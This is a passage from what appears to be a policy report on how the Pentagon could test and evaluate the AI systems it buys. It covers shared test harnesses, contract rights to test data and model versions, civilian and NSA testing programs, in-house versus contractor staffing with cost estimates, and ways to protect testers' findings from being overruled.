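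If every program used the same harness, a scoring error in it could also produce misleading results for every model tested, and agencies couldn't catch the error by comparing results, as they might with separate tools. The Pentagon could reduce that risk by continuing to run a few older tests alongside the shared harness. Owning the test questions and results would also help, because the Pentagon could then change suppliers without starting again.

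Companies had until 24 March to respond. By early December there was no public sign that the government had awarded a contract, so Mystic Depot shows what officials want but not that they have it.

The Defense Intelligence Agency had sent out a similar inquiry two months earlier. Its *Artificial Intelligence Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEVV) Capability Request for Information* (2026) asked companies for methods and automated tools to test AI used in analysis, intelligence collection, targeting and office work. Replies were due by 19 February. A request for information does not automatically lead to a purchase, and the agency has not made clear what came of this one. It stressed that it wanted to work with other agencies' testing projects and avoid duplicating them. That will take deliberate effort, because JATIC, Mystic Depot and the agency's own inquiry partly overlap.

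Shared software also won't settle how good a model has to be, because officials can run the same harness in every program and still apply a different pass mark in each. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, a policy proposal, argues that the Pentagon lacks standard safety benchmarks that it can enforce.

### What contract terms can secure

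GAO's review is the best recent evidence on access because its auditors read 44 contracts and agreements for 13 AI purchases and interviewed the officials who managed them. The sample does not represent the whole government, but several of the cases show what happens when a contract leaves out a term that evaluators later need.

The Pentagon first funded Maven without well-defined requirements so that it could buy new tools as quickly as possible. Officials at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over part of the program, told GAO that this left them unable to hold vendors accountable for weekly deliverables. They have been adding performance requirements to later contracts. They also began awarding small contracts to several vendors and testing their products before committing to a larger purchase, which lets the government compare products while the vendors still have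 a reason to cooperate.

Maven's staff found data rights harder. They held a two-day meeting of lawyers, program staff and contracting officers to work out which rights they needed to keep future contracts competitive, and still wanted more training afterwards. Specialists in AI testing could tell lawyers which records matter, but someone still has to write contract terms for those records that a company will sign.

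The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used computer vision to assess disaster damage from aerial images, but had not obtained the rights it needed to share the results with state and federal partners. For another tool, which helped communities write disaster plans, it used an existing contract because a new one would have taken too long. That contract did not let it require further testing after the award. FEMA later retired both tools. A military unit in a hurry could easily use an existing contract for the same reason, and then have no right to test the next version of its drone software.

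Government-wide guidance from April 2025 tells agencies to use test data that the vendor can't reach and that resembles the data the system will meet in use. It also calls for contract terms on testing, data ownership and avoiding dependence on one supplier. This largely matches the Pentagon's own manual. A useful contract for the drone software would add some specific rights:

- to run withheld footage through every new version before units receive it
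- to keep the results, including the errors, and share them across the services
- to keep using the old version if the new one fails
- to see the vendor's records of known faults

Commercial licences often make it harder to share results and software. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a paper for a Naval Postgraduate School symposium, notes that they can limit a product to particular programs, users or settings. Moving a model from one service to another may then require a legal review of each contract. Courtney, a Navy lieutenant, proposes a standard clause that would let every part of the department use, test and modify what any part has bought. The clause would apply only to new contracts, and some companies might refuse it or charge more.

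No contract clause guarantees that a developer will hand over its model weights, and Anthropic has told reporters that it does not share them. The Pentagon could still get much of the benefit of having the weights if a contract required the developer to keep a fixed version of the model running on a government network for a set period and to give notice before changing it.

Good contract terms help future purchases only if buyers remember them. Officials at all the agencies GAO reviewed said they had to work out on their own how to buy AI. At FEMA, staff noticed that the damage model had trouble distinguishing types of dwelling but did not record this, and the agency kept the vendor for another 12 months. GAO recommended that the Pentagon and the other agencies collect such lessons systematically and submit them to a shared library, and the Pentagon agreed. This would be one of the cheapest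 improvements, since it mostly requires people to record what they already know.

### What other agencies can test for the military

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, evaluates advanced AI models. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency in the Department of Commerce. Under voluntary agreements, developers let the center test models before release, mainly for risks involving cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

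The military can use those results to learn what a model might help an enemy or a careless user do, but it can learn much less from them about whether the model will summarise a patrol report correctly. NIST officials told GAO that no well-defined, universal AI tests exist, because the systems vary so much.

In summer 2026 NIST also started the AI Technology Evaluation, a voluntary program that grades models on data their developers have not seen. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* explains that the data is withheld to keep it from leaking into training. Data owners and model developers can take part. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the program covers only selected areas. The Pentagon could learn from its methods and perhaps contribute unclassified footage, but it would need a separate system for classified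 material.

Civilian testers depend on companies too. In October, Scale AI published a benchmark for judging the risks of models in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that it was the first product of the company's partnership with NIST's center, which is apparently now called CAISSI. If the Pentagon and NIST both use Scale's benchmarks, a second opinion from NIST may be less independent than it looks.

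The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Department of Defense, is better placed to handle secrets. In 2023 it opened an AI Security Center to help protect AI systems from attack, work that is well suited to red-teaming military models. Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, gave the agency a larger role. According to its text in the Federal Register, the order calls for a secret process to measure how capable AI models are at cyber operations, and the NSA's director decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives 1 August as the deadline for that process and for a system of early access.

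Breaking Defense (2026) reports that under the voluntary part of the order, developers would give the government access to covered models for 30 days before release. The Pentagon aims to deploy new models within 30 days after release, so early access could double the time available for testing. A three-week round of tests could finish before the model is released.

One difficulty is that the order is about cyber capability, so military users would need permission to run their own tests during those 30 days. Another is that companies can decline, and a developer with a weak model has the most reason to do so. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* that in late August the NSA's deputy director wanted access to "all" models but did not name the companies taking part.

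### Four ways to divide the work

The Pentagon could do most AI evaluation with its own staff, keep a small group of experts who direct contractors, give more of the work to research centers, or pay outside testers from a common pool and rotate them between programs. The table compares these options through judgments based on the evidence about each group, since nobody has tried all four on the same systems.

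| Arrangement | Skill | Access | Independence | Speed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly government staff | Strong on operations; AI specialists are hard to hire and keep | Best for secret data; still needs contract rights to see developers' records | No commercial interest, but exposed to pressure from superiors | Slow to build, fast once running | About $16 million a year for 50 people, busy or not |
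| Small government core directing contractors | Core designs tests and checks results; firms add specialists | Core holds the test data and releases what each job needs | Good if the core can reject a firm's work | Fast with standing orders | Lower when the workload varies |
| Stronger research centers | Deep, with long experience of defense | Good, including companies' confidential data | Few commercial conflicts, but dependent on sponsors | Limited by Congress's cap on staff years | About $21–23 million for 50 staff years, after inflation |
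| Pooled and rotating outside testers | Varies between firms | Each firm needs clearances and time to learn | Best protection from a single program manager | Slower whenever a new firm takes over | Adds rechecks and handovers |

Doing most of the work in-house suits tasks that recur constantly or involve the most secret data, such as testing every update to a targeting model. It is a poor fit for rare problems, because a team that needs an expert in attacks on speech recognition for three weeks a year would struggle to justify a permanent post.

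The government can avoid this by employing a core of experts and hiring outside specialists as needed. Suppose 15 of the 50 people are government staff, costing about $4.8 million a year, and outside specialists do the rest of the work at $420,000 per staff year, roughly the inflation-adjusted rate for the Institute for Defense Analyses. With a full workload, 35 outside staff years bring the total to $19.5 million, compared with $16 million for an all-government team. If the Pentagon needs only half of that outside work, the total falls to about $12.2 million. The mixed team is cheaper if the Pentagon buys fewer than about 27 outside staff years.

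The core may become too small to do its job. Fifteen people can't closely check the work of 35 contractors if they also have to write test plans, negotiate access and brief commanders. The core should at least be able to choose the test data, rerun a sample of the results and explain to a commander what the tests did not cover.

Research centers could fill part of this role, and they already have some of the equipment. MITRE's Federal AI Sandbox gives agencies access to computing power that few could buy alone and a secure place to experiment with AI. But the cap on staff years limits the centers' growth, and growth would do little to reduce their dependence on the offices that commission their work.

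A central office could deal with that dependence most directly by assigning testers from a pool and paying them, as in the Gujarat experiment, if enough firms have security clearances. Rerunning a fifth of the test cases would cost little if a computer scores them, but much more if the test needs a live flight.

These options can be combined. For most AI programs, a core of government staff with pooled contractors looks like the best option, because it needs the fewest scarce specialists while leaving the government in control of the test data. Research centers could help where companies won't trust a competitor with their records. The case for government staff running the tests themselves is stronger for the most dangerous uses, such as choosing targets, because staff will still need to understand how the system fails long after a contract ends.

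Under any of these arrangements, testers could accomplish more if the services accepted one another's evidence. Courtney describes an AI model that the Air Force has approved for monitoring aircraft engines. If the Navy wanted to adapt it for ship turbines, Navy testers would not even have to read the Air Force's results. Courtney suggests a joint board that would take three days to approve low-risk office tools, fifteen days for models that support missions, and, for weapons, as long as a full evaluation takes.

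The proposal could save a lot of repeated work, but Courtney gives no estimate of its cost and expects the services to resist it. A central board could also become a bottleneck, so Courtney proposes returning its powers to the services if it keeps missing its own deadlines in its first 18 months. Faster testing alone would not meet the 30-day target, because the separate approval to run software on military networks routinely takes three to six months.

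### Would in-house skill last?

One objection is that AI changes too fast for the government to keep up. Someone hired in 2022 to test image detectors may know little about AI agents that carry out long tasks. Hiring once won't solve this, and government staff don't get to build the newest models.

Knowledge of a particular model goes out of date within months, but knowing how to draw a fair sample, how many trials a claim needs, and to ask what the footage leaves out stays useful for decades. To keep its knowledge current, a 50-person team could spend one day a week on new models and methods. That would take ten staff years annually, worth about $3.2 million, and managers under pressure would be tempted to cut it first. Contractors also have to keep their knowledge current, and the government pays for their learning through their fees.

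Early access to models would also help here, since testers learn most by using them. So would exchanges with universities and research centers. A researcher on a two-year loan from a university may be more up to date than any permanent employee, but a permanent employee needs to be there to learn from them.

### What if officials overrule the testers?

The other objection is that better testers may not change anything. Suppose the government's team finds that the drone software misses a third of the trucks in snow, and a senior official fields it anyway. That may be reasonable if the unit is going to a desert, but it is a bad decision if the official's only reason is to meet a promised date. FAA managers overruled their own experts on the 737 MAX, so expertise within government is not enough.

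Contractors have even less power, since an official can ignore their report and not hire them again. Government testers can have a legal duty to report and some job protection. The Pentagon could strengthen the testers' position by requiring officials who reject a finding to sign a short explanation, and by letting testers send the finding to the independent test office. An official who has to sign a statement accepting that a system misses a third of the trucks in snow is more likely to tell the unit that will use it.

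A signed record does not protect the team itself, however. In 2025 one memo removed most of the independent test office's staff and ended its outside support within days. Any new evaluation team could be cut by a similar order unless Congress set a minimum size for it in law. Keeping copies of the test data and tools at more than one organisation would also help, because a later team could then build on the earlier team's work.
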